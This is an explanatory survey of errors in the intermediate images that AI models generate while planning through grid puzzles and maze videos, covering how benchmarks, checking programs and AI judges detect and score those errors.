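# Errors in the intermediate images that AI models generate while planning

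## How a model plans by drawing successive states

In planning by drawing, an AI model works through a spatial problem by generating a picture of the situation after each move, called a generated state, and continuing from that picture. It is the visual counterpart of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many systems that plan this way are unified multimodal models, in which a single model both reads and generates text and images. Researchers study generated states mostly in small grid puzzles, because a program can work out the correct situation after every move and draw it for comparison.

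Researchers are interested in the method for two reasons. First, text loses spatial detail. In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write out a puzzle's layout in coordinates before planning, and 25.7% of the descriptions did not match the puzzle. Second, a series of pictures lets a person inspect the plan step by step. However, a wrong picture misleads that person and may mislead the model, and a correct one explains little if the model does not work from it. Good planning may not require visible pictures. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) reports strong results on one of the puzzles described below from a model that keeps its visual steps in an internal numerical form instead of drawing them.

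### The planning loop

A run starts with an image of the puzzle and, in most systems, a written instruction that gives the rules and the goal. The model chooses a move and generates an image of the puzzle after that move. It then uses this image as input when choosing the next move. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or the run ends early. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) stopped a run when the model solved the puzzle in the fewest possible moves, made an invalid move or used that many moves without solving it. The final answer is usually a list of moves.

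This procedure is called step-by-step drawing. Two similar procedures have no loop. In one, generate-then-answer, the model makes one helper image and does the rest in text. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, that image was the original puzzle with grid lines and coordinates added. In the other, the model draws its whole answer at once, such as a route across a map.

For a system that works in images alone, Xu and colleagues write the loop as

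$$\hat{v}_i \sim \pi_\theta(v_i \mid v_0, \hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{v}_{i-1})$$

Here $v_0$ is the start image, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the hat marks an image that the model generated. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the image from a probability distribution, so the same puzzle can give different chains on different runs. Each generated image depends on the start image and all the images generated before it. Only $v_0$ is certain to be correct, because the other images to the right of the bar are the model's own output and may contain errors.

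Some systems shorten the history. In *UniCanvas* (2026), the model receives only the most recent image, which makes training more efficient and, according to the paper, reduces performance only slightly. Shortening the history also changes which errors the model can recover from. If an obstacle disappears from one image, the model no longer has the start image showing the obstacle, as it would with the full history.

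### Images only, text with images, and video

The system in *Visual Planning* uses no text. It is built on the Large Vision Model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained only on images and video. An image tokenizer converts each picture into 256 codes from a fixed set and can convert codes back into a picture. The model generates these codes one after another, much as a language model generates words. Because the model never names its moves, a program recovers the plan by comparing consecutive pictures. If the figure is one cell further left in the new picture, the move was "left". The best version averaged 80.6% exact match over three kinds of puzzle. Exact match is the share of puzzles in which the whole plan is valid and as short as possible.

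Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT), which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, introduced, alternates text and images. With $x$ for the puzzle, $z$ for a step in text and $v$ for an image, the two halves of the cycle are

$$\hat{v}_i \sim P_\theta(v_i \mid \hat{z}_1, \hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{v}_{i-1}, \hat{z}_i)$$

$$\hat{z}_{i+1} \sim P_\theta(z_{i+1} \mid x, \hat{z}_1, \hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{z}_i, \hat{v}_i)$$

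The model generates each image from the text and images before it, and each new piece of text from the puzzle and everything generated so far. In the MVoT experiments, the puzzle came with a full list of moves, and the model had to carry them out in pictures and pick the outcome from a few options, such as "the agent falls into a hole". Because the model did not choose the moves, these experiments test simulation more than planning, and a wrong picture is always a failure to show the result of a known move.

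During training, the model drew each new picture from a correct previous one, but in use it draws from its own previous picture. Li, Wu and colleagues treat these as two different settings and call the first "image editing", because the model makes a single change to a correct picture. Good results in image editing do not guarantee a good sequence of pictures.

Video models seem to follow the same loop, with many more pictures. In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) described them as models in which every frame builds on the frames before it. They trained such a model on videos of mazes being solved. A search program found the shortest route through each maze, and a renderer turned it into an eight-second clip of 192 frames.

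Most current video models, however, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. Each step updates the entire clip, and the update of each frame depends on all the others, including later ones, so no frame is finished before the rest (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Memento*). *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in half-finished clips. Early in the process, a maze video showed several candidate routes at once, and the weaker ones faded as more noise was removed. In a separate test, adding fresh noise to all frames at a single step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Adding noise to a single frame at every step did much less damage, because the model could repair that frame from its neighbours. The comparison is a little uneven, since the first treatment affects the whole clip and the second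 only a small part of it, but the result fits the models' design.

When an illegal move appears halfway through such a clip, the model generates the faulty frame and the later frames together, so it does not compute the later frames from the faulty one.

Two video systems from November 2026 again use the loop in which a finished picture serves as the basis for the next step. *Memento* divides a long clip into short passes, each starting from the finished last frame of the previous one. In *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the model generates one segment at a time from all earlier segments until it produces a special end frame.

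### The puzzles

Four puzzles supply most of the evidence.

FrozenLake shows a square grid of ice, usually between 3×3 and 6×6 cells. An elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a hole, and it moves one cell up, down, left or right. The comic-style artwork and textured background give a model more detail to redraw than the other puzzles in the early studies. Xu and colleagues ask for a shortest route, while any safe route counts in the version that *JUICE* (2026) describes, from a benchmark named VSP. In that version, a move off the edge leaves the elf where it was, so an unchanged picture can be the correct result of a move.

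In Maze, the obstacles are walls between cells. A picture can therefore show the agent in a valid cell that it had no legal way of entering, and only a comparison with the previous picture reveals the error. In the *Visual Planning* version, the path runs from a green circle to a red flag. In the MVoT version, the task is to identify which of four lettered cells the agent ends up in. The MVoT pictures show the path so far as a trail of red arrows, so each new picture has to preserve a longer trail than the last.

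In MiniBehavior, the agent, a red triangle, must fetch a printer and put it on a table, which appears as a block of brown cells. Besides the four moves, the agent can "pick" and "drop", and MVoT adds an action for switching the printer on. The agent can pick up the printer only from a cell next to it and drop it only from a cell next to the table. It cannot cross the table, nor the printer's cell until it has picked the printer up. The printer then disappears from the picture, so a missing printer is correct after a pick but an error before one. In MVoT, a viewer cannot tell which case applies from the picture alone, because some puzzles start without a printer; the accompanying text records what the agent carries. Tian and colleagues give a general rule for such cases, that the next step should be computable from what the frame shows. A FrozenLake picture satisfies this rule because it shows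 the elf, the holes and the gift.

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked cells. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a legal push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) compares Sokoban with mazes and notes that planning is easier in a maze because moves are reversible. A model also has to get more right in each Sokoban picture, because a push moves both the player and one box, and every other box has to stay where it was.

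### Intended, rendered and read states

When text and images alternate, a single step can go wrong in more than one place. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, split each step into four operations: observing the last picture, deciding on a move, writing a drawing instruction, and drawing. They also track three versions of the situation on the board. The intended state is what the model's text or chosen move calls for, the rendered state is what the generated image shows, and the read state is what the model takes the image to show when it continues.

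If $\hat{w}_i$, $w_i^V$ and $\tilde{w}_i$ stand for these three at step $i$, and $d$ measures how far two situations differ, there are two separate errors:

$$d(\hat{w}_i, w_i^V) \quad \text{and} \quad d(w_i^V, \tilde{w}_i)$$

The left-hand term is the drawing error, the difference between what the text specified and what the picture shows. The right-hand term is the reading error, the difference between what the picture shows and the model's interpretation of it. Both are zero when the step goes well.

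A 3×3 FrozenLake puzzle from *Visual Planning* is small enough to show each of them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hole | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | ice | gift | hole |
| Row 3 | ice | ice | elf |

The shortest solution is "left, up". If the model's text gives "left" as the next move, the intended state has the elf in row 3, column 2, and everything else unchanged. If the new picture shows the elf in column 1, or leaves out the hole in row 2, the rendered state differs from the intended one.

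Suppose the image correctly shows the elf in column 2, but the next text places the elf in column 3, where it started. The model has misread the image, so it will probably choose "left" again, and the elf will walk past the column with the gift.

The two errors can also hide each other. Suppose the picture wrongly shows the elf in column 1, but the text continues as though the elf were in column 2, as planned. The read state then matches the intended state, the model chooses "up", and the answer "left, up" is correct despite the picture. Disregarding the image can also do harm. In a maze example from Li, Zhou and colleagues, the model drew a path through walls and then wrote that the path touched none.

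An image can accurately show the intended state even when the move is a bad one. If the text gives "up" as the move from the starting cell, the elf lands in the hole, and a picture of the elf in the hole correctly shows the result.

How much of this an observer can establish depends on the system's design. MVoT receives its moves from outside, so an observer knows exactly what state each picture should show. An images-only system does not output its intended moves. If its elf jumps from the starting cell straight to the gift, an observer cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the model planned an illegal diagonal move or planned "left" and drew it badly. When a model generates all the frames of a video together, it never reads a finished picture, so the idea of a read state does not clearly apply.

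### Invalid steps and wasteful ones

A plan can also fail even if every picture is sound. Xu and colleagues classify each step by whether the rules allow the change between two pictures and whether it shortens the remaining distance to the goal, counted in moves. In the example, the elf starts two moves from the gift. Moving left reduces the distance to one, so that step is optimal. Moving left again takes the elf to the corner, which is two moves from the gift, so that step is valid but wasteful. The picture shows a legal situation, and the elf can still reach the gift by going up and then right.

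Moving up from the starting cell is invalid because it ends in a hole. The diagonal jump to the gift is also invalid, even though it cuts the distance from two to zero, and a picture from which the elf has disappeared is invalid too. Because invalid steps are more serious than wasteful ones, *Visual Planning* trains the model with a reward of 1 for an optimal step, 0 for a wasteful one and −5 for an invalid one.

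Exact match counts both the detour through the corner and the fall into the hole as failures, whereas the VSP rule that any safe route succeeds would accept the detour. A low exact-match score can therefore come from illegal pictures, poor routes drawn correctly, or both.

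## How errors in a generated state are detected and counted

To count errors in generated states, researchers need to work out what board state each image shows. A program can do this by comparing cells, or another AI model can look at the image and judge it. The count leaves out any error that the method does not check for.

### The rule-based checker in *Visual Planning*

The program that Xu and colleagues use to recover moves from consecutive pictures works as follows:

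1. Cut both pictures into cells, one for each cell of the puzzle.
2. Turn them grey, so that the comparison depends more on shapes than on colours.
3. Take the cell that held the agent in the earlier picture and measure its overlap with each cell of the new picture. The cell with the highest overlap becomes the agent's new position.
4. Infer the move from the two positions and test it against the rules. In Maze, for example, a move through a wall is invalid.
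5. Compare every cell with the same cell in the earlier picture and mark those that differ by more than a set threshold. Two marked cells suggest that the agent left one and entered the other. A single marked cell means that the agent has disappeared, so the step is invalid.

Step 3 uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the area that they cover together. Step 5 uses the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the $N$ pairs of pixels in two cells:

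$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(a_k-b_k)^2$$

In the 3×3 FrozenLake example, the elf starts in the bottom right corner. If it moves left, the corner cell and the cell to its left both change, but if it vanishes, only the corner cell changes.

The threshold is necessary because two pictures of the same situation are never identical. When Xu and colleagues used the image tokenizer to convert true images into codes and back, without any prediction by the model, the resulting images had visible flaws. The threshold has to be higher than the differences these flaws produce.

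For MiniBehavior, the program also detects a "pick" when the overlap at the printer's cell falls below a threshold, and a "drop" when a table cell changes strongly. During training, any picture the program cannot parse counts as an invalid step.

### What this checker can miss

The published rules cover pictures in which one or two cells change. They do not cover a picture in which the elf moves correctly and a hole disappears, which changes three cells. A redrawn wall in Maze may not reach the threshold, because the walls are thin lines between cells and take up few pixels.

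The program can also miss or misclassify a duplicate agent. If the elf moves correctly and a copy of it appears elsewhere, the overlap step picks whichever elf matches better and ignores the other. If the elf stays where it was and a copy appears in the next cell, only one cell has changed, so the program reports a disappearance. The step is still correctly marked invalid, but a count of disappearances from such a program may include some duplicates.

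The program also compares each picture with the one before it. If a hole fades a little at every step, each change could stay below the threshold even though the hole is gone by the end.

Xu and colleagues leave some special cases out of their description, so the code may catch more than this. They acknowledge that they have not tried the method on more complex images. The same program supplies the reward in training, so errors it misses go unpenalized there too.

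### Scores for whole plans

Xu and colleagues report two scores for a complete run. Suppose that the shortest plan has $n$ moves and that there are $M$ different plans of that length. Let $v_j^{(m)}$ be the state after move $j$ in plan $m$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Exact match (EM) and progress rate (PR) are then

$$\mathrm{EM}=\max_{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat v_j=v_j^{(m)}\big] \qquad \mathrm{PR}=\max_{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{j}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat v_k=v_k^{(m)}\big]$$

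The products drop to zero at the first mismatch, so exact match is 1 only if every step agrees with one of the shortest plans, while progress rate gives credit for the steps before the mismatch. Two states count as equal if the same move leads to both, even when their pixels differ. A picture that is blurred or has a damaged wall can therefore count as correct if the program still finds the right move.

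Like exact match, progress rate does not separate bad drawing from bad planning. In the 3×3 example, where the shortest plan is "left, up", one run might take the detour "left, left, up, right". In another, the elf might move left and then disappear. Both runs would score 0 on exact match and one half on progress rate.

A third figure, the invalid-failure ratio, does separate them. It is the share of failed runs that contain at least one invalid step. On FrozenLake it was 36.9% for the best version of the model and 60.6% for a version trained only to imitate correct plans. These ratios understate the gap because the best version also failed less often, on 8.4% of the puzzles compared with 24.6%. About 3% of all the best version's runs contained an invalid step, compared with about 15% of the other version's.

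Other benchmarks compare the model's moves with a single reference plan. Zhu and colleagues object that requiring an exact match rejects other valid plans, and that scoring moves one by one gives credit for overlap with the reference even when the plan fails. They instead run each answer through a solver and report separately how many plans work and how many are also as short as possible. *Visual Planning* uses exact match but accepts any shortest plan, so the only valid plans it rejects are longer than necessary.

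Some tests do not score the pictures. In the maze task of *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), the model has to draw the maze after every move, changing only a blue dot. Both listed measures apply only to the moves it writes at the end.

### MVoT's four measures

For MVoT, Li and colleagues scored the pictures themselves:

| Measure | What it records | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization accuracy | Whether the picture shows the change that the next move calls for | 0.934 | 0.968 |
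| Pattern redundancy | Unintended patterns outside the area that should change (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| Correct steps | Average number of correct pictures before the first error | 8.44 | 6.75 |
| Correct ratio | The same run of correct pictures as a share of the whole sequence | 0.945 | 0.962 |

These values measure only the agent's position, not whether the printer, the table or the maze walls stayed correct, and they cover only Maze and MiniBehavior. Li and colleagues left out FrozenLake because its detailed artwork made automatic scoring difficult. They also saw details blur most often in FrozenLake, so the high scores come from the two easier cases.

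The number of correct steps depends heavily on the length of the puzzle. It rose from 4.65 in 3×3 mazes to 10.03 in 6×6 mazes because the larger mazes have longer sequences, even though the correct ratio fell from 0.949 to 0.926.

Pattern redundancy appears to measure the share of puzzles, rather than pictures, that contain stray patterns. On 7×7 MiniBehavior boards, the reported value of 0.0349 matches 14 of the 401 test puzzles. If so, the Maze value means that about one puzzle in ten had stray patterns, and the rate per picture could be much lower.

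### Checking every cell

*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives models 6×6 mazes with black blocks as walls and uses a stricter program to check the whole board. The program assigns each cell a colour from a fixed palette, based on a 75% majority of its pixels, and compares the resulting grid with the correct one, so a missing wall block or a second agent makes the image wrong.

One evaluation of six systems measured the share of pictures that were correct and the share of runs in which every picture was correct, along with the same two scores for the written moves. Picture scores were close to zero. GPT-4.1 combined with OpenAI's image generator got 49.0% of the written moves right but only 0.8% of the pictures, and four of the six systems produced no correct maze pictures.

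An accurate picture of a wrong move counts as an error because the correct grids follow the one shortest route. But wrong moves cannot be the main cause of the low scores here, since the GPT-4.1 system wrote a fully correct list of moves in 18.1% of runs and drew a fully correct series of pictures in only 0.7%. Strictness about layout may also lower the scores. If the model redraws the maze slightly shifted or enlarged, the maze no longer lines up with the cells the program expects, and the score does not distinguish this from a maze with the wrong walls.

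### Similarity to the true image

Another approach is to measure how closely a generated state resembles the true image. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SVoT*, built a score of this kind that works cell by cell and gives extra weight to the objects. It multiplies a structure term by a sharpness term:

$$r_v = r_{\text{str}}\cdot r_{\text{qua}}$$

$$r_{\text{str}}=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}\big[S_{ij}\ge 0.8\big] \qquad S_{ij}=0.4\,s_{\text{hash}}+0.3\,s_{\text{edge}}+0.3\,s_{\text{color}}$$

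$$r_{\text{qua}}=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\phi(\hat v;\Omega)}{\phi(v;\Omega)+\epsilon},\,0,\,1\right)$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between a generated cell and the true one. To compute $s_{\text{hash}}$, the program shrinks both cells to 8×8 grey pixels, marks which pixels are brighter than average, and compares the two patterns. $s_{\text{edge}}$ is the overlap between their outlines, and $s_{\text{color}}$ is the correlation between their colour distributions. A cell's score is its weight $w_{ij}$ if $S_{ij}$ is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

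The set $\Omega$ contains the foreground cells, which the program identifies by their varied colours in the true image. A foreground cell weighs ten times as much as a background cell, and the weights add up to 1. The function $\phi$ measures sharpness in the foreground cells, so $r_{\text{qua}}$ lowers the score of a blurred picture. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

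This score can stay high even when the state is wrong. For example, a 4×4 picture with five foreground cells weighted 10 each and eleven background cells weighted 1 each has a total weight of 61 before scaling. If the picture is sharp and correct except that the player stands one cell away from the right place, on what should be background, it loses 10 for the cell the player should occupy and 1 for the cell where it appears. Its structure term is then 50/61, or 0.82. The sharpness term lowers the full score further, because the cell where the player should stand shows plain background. If the only error is an extra player on a background cell, the picture loses 1 and the sharpness term is unaffected, so the full score is 0.98.

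MVoT averaged 0.80 on the harder Sokoban tests, which had longer lists of moves and more objects than the training puzzles. At the end of each run, the model also had to state the positions of the player and all the boxes. It did so correctly in 4 of 120 tests (3.3%) on each of the 4×4 and 5×5 board sizes, and in 8 of 120 (6.7%) on 6×6 boards.

The two numbers measure different things, because the score applies to pictures and the final state is text. Some of the failures may be reading errors, in which the model misinterprets a correct picture. Lei and colleagues know which object belongs in each cell of their own puzzles, so they also checked the pictures directly. Every object was right, with none added, in 60.8% of MVoT's harder Sokoban pictures on 4×4 boards and 53.3% on 6×6 boards. The similarity scores for the same pictures were 0.81 and 0.77, which made the pictures look more accurate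 than they were.

MVoT's results on two puzzles also suggest that similar visual scores do not imply similar accuracy about the final state. In a puzzle modelled on Pac-Man, where the player collects coins, its visual score was 0.795, almost the same as in Sokoban, but it stated the final state correctly more often, in 27% to 47% of cases depending on board size. Part of that difference must come from the question, since the Pac-Man answer is one position and a coin count, whereas Sokoban requires the position of every box.

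Differences between models are also hard to judge on this scale. Lei and colleagues' best model, which they trained partly on the visual score, reached 0.86 on the harder Sokoban tests, just 0.06 above MVoT. It described the final state correctly in 48% to 68% of cases.

### Choosing an answer and stating it

The form of the question can change a result as much as the choice of model. On the ordinary 4×4 Sokoban tests, MVoT gave the right final state 73.3% of the time when choosing from four options, but only 15.0% of the time without options. On the harder tests, the figures were 61.7% and 3.3%.

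Guessing explains only part of the gap. A model that knew the answer in 15% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would choose correctly about 36% of the time. Partial knowledge probably helps too, because a model that has followed the player but lost track of a box can rule out every option with the wrong player position. Lei and colleagues tried to make options harder to rule out by keeping the wrong coordinates within two cells of the right ones and making one wrong option partly correct.

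They found a similar gap in a version of their own model that had learned only from worked examples, and they conclude that this version relied on shortcuts. In 6×6 mazes, it chose the right answer 83.3% of the time when given options but stated it only 38.3% of the time without them. The full version scored 90.0% and 81.7%, so the two versions look almost equally good when tested with options.

The accuracies in the original MVoT paper, which range from 86% on FrozenLake to 95% on MiniBehavior, all come from multiple-choice questions. When Lei and colleagues tested MVoT on 4×4 FrozenLake boards, it scored 86.7% with answer options and 46.7% without them. Zhu and colleagues require a complete list of moves instead of using multiple choice because, they report, unified multimodal models often score close to chance on multiple-choice questions, which makes the results unstable.

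### Another model as judge

Programs that compare cells need a fixed layout, so for less regular pictures researchers often ask another AI model to judge whether a drawing is correct. In the geometry tasks of *Uni-MMMU*, Zou and colleagues give the judge model the original figure, the drawing instruction, the correct figure and the generated one. They tell it to accept small differences in style but no geometric errors.

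Judging a generated image is harder without a correct one to compare it with. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) uses a model to judge sequences of maze images in which a red path grows from one image to the next. The judge's instructions treat the solved maze as optional. Without it, the judge must rely on the rules alone, finding the walls and following the path itself, and it can misread an image just as a planning model can.

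Studies of model judges on other tasks give mixed results. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), which tests video models that simulate changing scenes, found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Where a judge and the human raters disagreed, the raters tended to disagree among themselves too. These findings are reassuring for videos, where opinions can reasonably differ. Agreement with raters is weaker evidence of accuracy in a grid puzzle, which has a correct state, because several raters can overlook the same missing wall.

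*WindowsWorld* (2026) examined a judge that follows AI agents as they operate desktop programs. Over 518 checkpoints, the judge agreed closely with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But it sometimes passed a step because the record of actions looked successful, even though another window hid the actual result. A judge that reads a planning model's text alongside its pictures could make a similar mistake by accepting a picture because the text describes the right move.

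A judge can agree well with people on single cases and still rank systems incorrectly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studied models that answer questions even though the visual evidence is invalid. A judge that could see the images agreed with people better than one that read only the text (kappa 0.63 versus 0.47). Human raters found the highest rate of such answers, 39%, in the unmodified model, and a rate of 22% in one of the modified versions. The judge that saw the images ranked that version as worse than the unmodified model.

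## Objects and walls that fail to stay the same

When the elf moves one cell on a 6×6 FrozenLake board, two cells of the picture change and the other 34 should stay the same. A persistence error is a change in something that should have stayed the same between two images, such as a wall that moves or a hole that closes. These errors matter because the unchanged cells contain most of the information needed for the next move. In the 3×3 example, the elf has to go left and then up because the cell above it is a hole. If that hole disappears from the picture, going up and then left looks just as short and safe.

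A planning model has many chances to make such errors because it redraws the whole picture after every move. Suppose it redraws each unchanged cell correctly 99% of the time and errors in different cells are independent. On a 6×6 board with 34 unchanged cells, the probability that all of them are correct is $0.99^{34}$, or about 0.71. On a 10×10 board with 98 unchanged cells, it falls to 0.37. Real errors are probably not independent, since a shift or a change of colour affects many cells together. Even so, a model that draws single cells well can often make a mistake somewhere on the board.

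### Agents that vanish or appear twice

When an agent moves, a correct image shows it only in its new cell. If the model clears the old cell but does not draw the agent in the new one, the agent vanishes. If it draws the agent in the new cell without clearing the old one, the image shows two agents.

Xu and colleagues found that the elf disappeared in some of their best system's failed FrozenLake runs, even though they had penalized disappearances during training. Other failed runs contained contradictory moves, such as left and right at once, which probably means an elf appeared on both sides of its old cell.

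The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them separately. The share of runs with a detected disappearance can't be higher than the share with any invalid step. For the best version, the share with any invalid step was about 6% on Maze, 7% on MiniBehavior and 3% on FrozenLake. For the version that only imitated correct plans, it was about 30% on Maze and 52% on MiniBehavior. Disappearances are probably rarer, since these figures also include other invalid steps, such as moves through walls.

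Video models also make both errors, as Wan and colleagues documented in VR-Bench, their benchmark of maze-solving videos. In one clip, a blue object starts out correctly and then vanishes, leaving only the trace of its path. In another, the moving object appears in two places at once, and its path never reaches the goal.

The program that scores routes in VR-Bench follows the agent with an object tracker and reuses the agent's last known position when the tracker loses it. An agent that vanishes for a few frames and then returns may therefore still get credit for its route.

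The problem also occurs outside grid puzzles. *MMGR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning tasks for image and video generators, includes a navigation video in which Google's Veo-3 adds a second agent. Errors in such scenes are difficult to count automatically. On that type of task, an AI judge agreed with human labels for only 53.5% of Veo-3's results.

### Objects that change into others or start to move

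An object can stay in the picture but turn into something else. In one VR-Bench clip, the target is a carrot at the start and a red dot later. Coloured dots are common in mazes, so the model may have replaced an unusual object with a typical one, although one clip is not enough to confirm this.

Another clip should show a puck sliding into a hole. Instead, the hole slides towards the puck and turns into a green sphere. In a third, a green ball should travel to a red target, but both move. In a fourth, an object unrelated to the task starts to move while the object that should move stays still.

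A moving goal can be hard to notice from the last frame of a clip, which may show the ball and the goal together, just as it would if the ball had travelled the whole way. The viewer has to compare the last frame with the first to see that the goal has moved.

Wan and colleagues show one clip of each of these errors but do not report how often they occur. Their AI judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each video, including whether the moving object stays consistent and whether the maze keeps its structure. The published score is the total number of passes, so it does not show whether a video lost points for a changed object, a changed maze or an implausible movement. On regular mazes, the average total for models without maze training ranged from 0.8 out of 5 for Veo-3.1-fast to 3.9 for OpenAI's Sora-2.

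### Altered walls

The maze rubric in *VGI-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for video generators, requires that walls never appear, disappear, move, change colour or become distorted during the clip.

A single altered cell can change the solution to a maze. Zhu and colleagues test models on 10×10 mazes in which exactly one path connects any two open cells. An extra wall cell on the path to the goal makes the maze unsolvable, and a missing wall cell can open a shortcut. Changing a cell's colour can have either effect, because dark cells are walls and off-white cells are open.

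Models alter mazes even when the instructions forbid it. The VR-Bench prompts ask for a fixed camera, no zoom and no change in the layout. Wan and colleagues still observed clips in which the maze differed from frame to frame. To measure this, they defined Maze Fidelity (MF), which compares the background of each sampled frame with that of the first:

$$\mathrm{MF}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{\big|\{p:|I_0(p)-I_i(p)|>\tau\}\big|}{N_i}\right)$$

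The sum runs over $M$ sampled frames. The background is $I_0$ in the first frame and $I_i$ in frame $i$, and the program can compare $N_i$ of its pixels. The fraction is the share of those pixels whose value has changed by more than the threshold $\tau$. The results for November 2025, in percent, were:

| Model | Regular | Irregular | Trapfield | 3D | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora-2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
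| MiniMax-Hailuo-2.3 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Seedance-1.0-pro | 87.7 | 97.2 | 64.3 | 86.3 | 83.0 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 85.5 | 97.4 | 83.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Veo-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 89.3 | 82.2 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Wan2.5-i2v-preview | 69.2 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| Kling-v1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | 54.4 | 84.9 | 72.9 |
| Veo-3.1-fast | 43.2 | 86.3 | 22.5 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Wan-R1 (Wan2.2 after training on mazes) | 91.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 94.1 |

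Irregular mazes have curved paths, and Trapfield has trap cells instead of walls. The 3D mazes consist of stacked cubes and ladders.

Maze Fidelity measures changed pixels rather than changed walls. In a 7×7 grid, one cell covers about 2% of the picture, so an otherwise perfect clip with one wall cell missing throughout would score about 98%, higher than Sora-2's average on any type of maze. An average of 96.5% could result from a wrong wall in most clips, or from correct walls with slight changes in colour.

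Very low scores are also hard to interpret. Veo-3.1-fast's 22.5% on Trapfield means that, on average, more than three quarters of the compared pixels changed. This suggests a change to the whole picture, such as a shift, a zoom or new colours, rather than many separate errors in the traps. The researchers had to add black borders to the mazes for Veo and crop the borders out afterwards, which could have caused some misalignment. But they did the same for Sora-2, which had the highest scores for regular mazes, so borders and cropping alone do not explain the result.

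A model can keep a maze stable and still plan badly. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B preserved 97.4% of the background in irregular mazes but reached the goal in only 12.5% of them. A clip in which almost nothing happened would score close to 100% on background preservation.

*MMGR* uses a program that reconstructs the path from the pixels and checks every frame of a video. A path passes only if it preserves the layout, avoids the walls and reaches the target. The best image generator, Google's Nano-banana Pro, passed 9.17% of the mazes, and Veo-3 passed 3.67%. The program agreed with human labels in 95.6% to 100% of sampled cases, depending on the model. The agreement may be high partly because many failures were obvious.

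These pass rates do not measure how often walls change, because a path that crosses an intact wall also fails. Every video model scored zero on the benchmark's Sudoku task, but those scores do not measure how often the printed clues change either, because models sometimes alter the clues and also break the rules for rows and columns.

### Stray marks and blurred detail

Some persistence errors add marks that belong to no object, such as the stray patterns Li and colleagues counted in MVoT's pictures. In FrozenLake, where details blurred most often, the ice background also changed slightly from one picture to the next.

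Most of these changes do not alter the state of the puzzle. A smudge on the ice does not turn it into a hole, but it can make the cell harder for the model, a person or a checking program to interpret.

The model can also make the opposite error. Li and colleagues report that it often tried to reproduce irrelevant details, such as the pattern of the ice, and overlooked the change the move called for. The background may then look right while the agent is still in its old cell. As a possible remedy, they suggest guidance, a technique from diffusion models that strengthens the instruction's influence on the picture.

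### Detail lost in the image tokenizer

Part of the blurring comes from the image tokenizer. It describes each region of a picture by a vector $z$, a list of numbers, and then replaces the vector with the nearest of the vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$ in its codebook, the fixed set of available codes:

$$k^*=\arg\min_k \lVert z-e_k\rVert^2$$

The decoder receives only the code $k^*$, so it draws every region assigned to that code from the same vector, $e_{k^*}$. The difference between $z$ and $e_{k^*}$ is lost. If two slightly different patches of ice receive the same code, the decoder lacks the information that distinguished them.

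The model in *Visual Planning* uses 256 codes for each picture. If they cover the picture evenly, each cell gets about 28 codes on a 3×3 board but only 7 on a 6×6 board, which leaves less room for the details of the elf or a hole. Simple symbols, such as those in MiniBehavior, seem to need fewer codes. Accuracy on that task was higher on 8×8 boards than on 7×7 boards, even though an 8×8 board leaves only four codes per cell. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger boards were no harder to plan on because they still contained just one table and one printer.

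True FrozenLake images that the tokenizer had only encoded and decoded had flaws similar to those in the model's predictions, and were of comparable quality. The tokenizer therefore accounts for much of the damaged artwork.

When the elf disappears, the more likely cause is that the model predicted codes for plain ice instead of the elf. The test does not explain the disappearance, because the same tokenizer processes every picture and the elf remains visible in most runs.

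The damaged artwork had little effect on planning. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own picture with a true image at every step, exact match on FrozenLake rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. They believe that reinforcement learning, which used the checking program's rewards, helped keep the important objects recognizable, because the model received a penalty for any picture the program could not interpret.

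Li and colleagues used another method to prepare MVoT for the damage its tokenizer does to images. During training, they encoded and decoded the input images a random number of times, from 0 to 10, so the model learned to work from imperfect pictures as well as clean ones.

### Which codes the model treats as alike

A model that predicts image codes has two vectors for each code. One is in the tokenizer's codebook and determines what the decoder draws, so codes with nearby codebook vectors should produce similar images. The other is the token embedding, which the language model uses to process sequences of text and image codes. Because developers train the tokenizer separately from the language model, two codes can be close together in the codebook but far apart in the embeddings.

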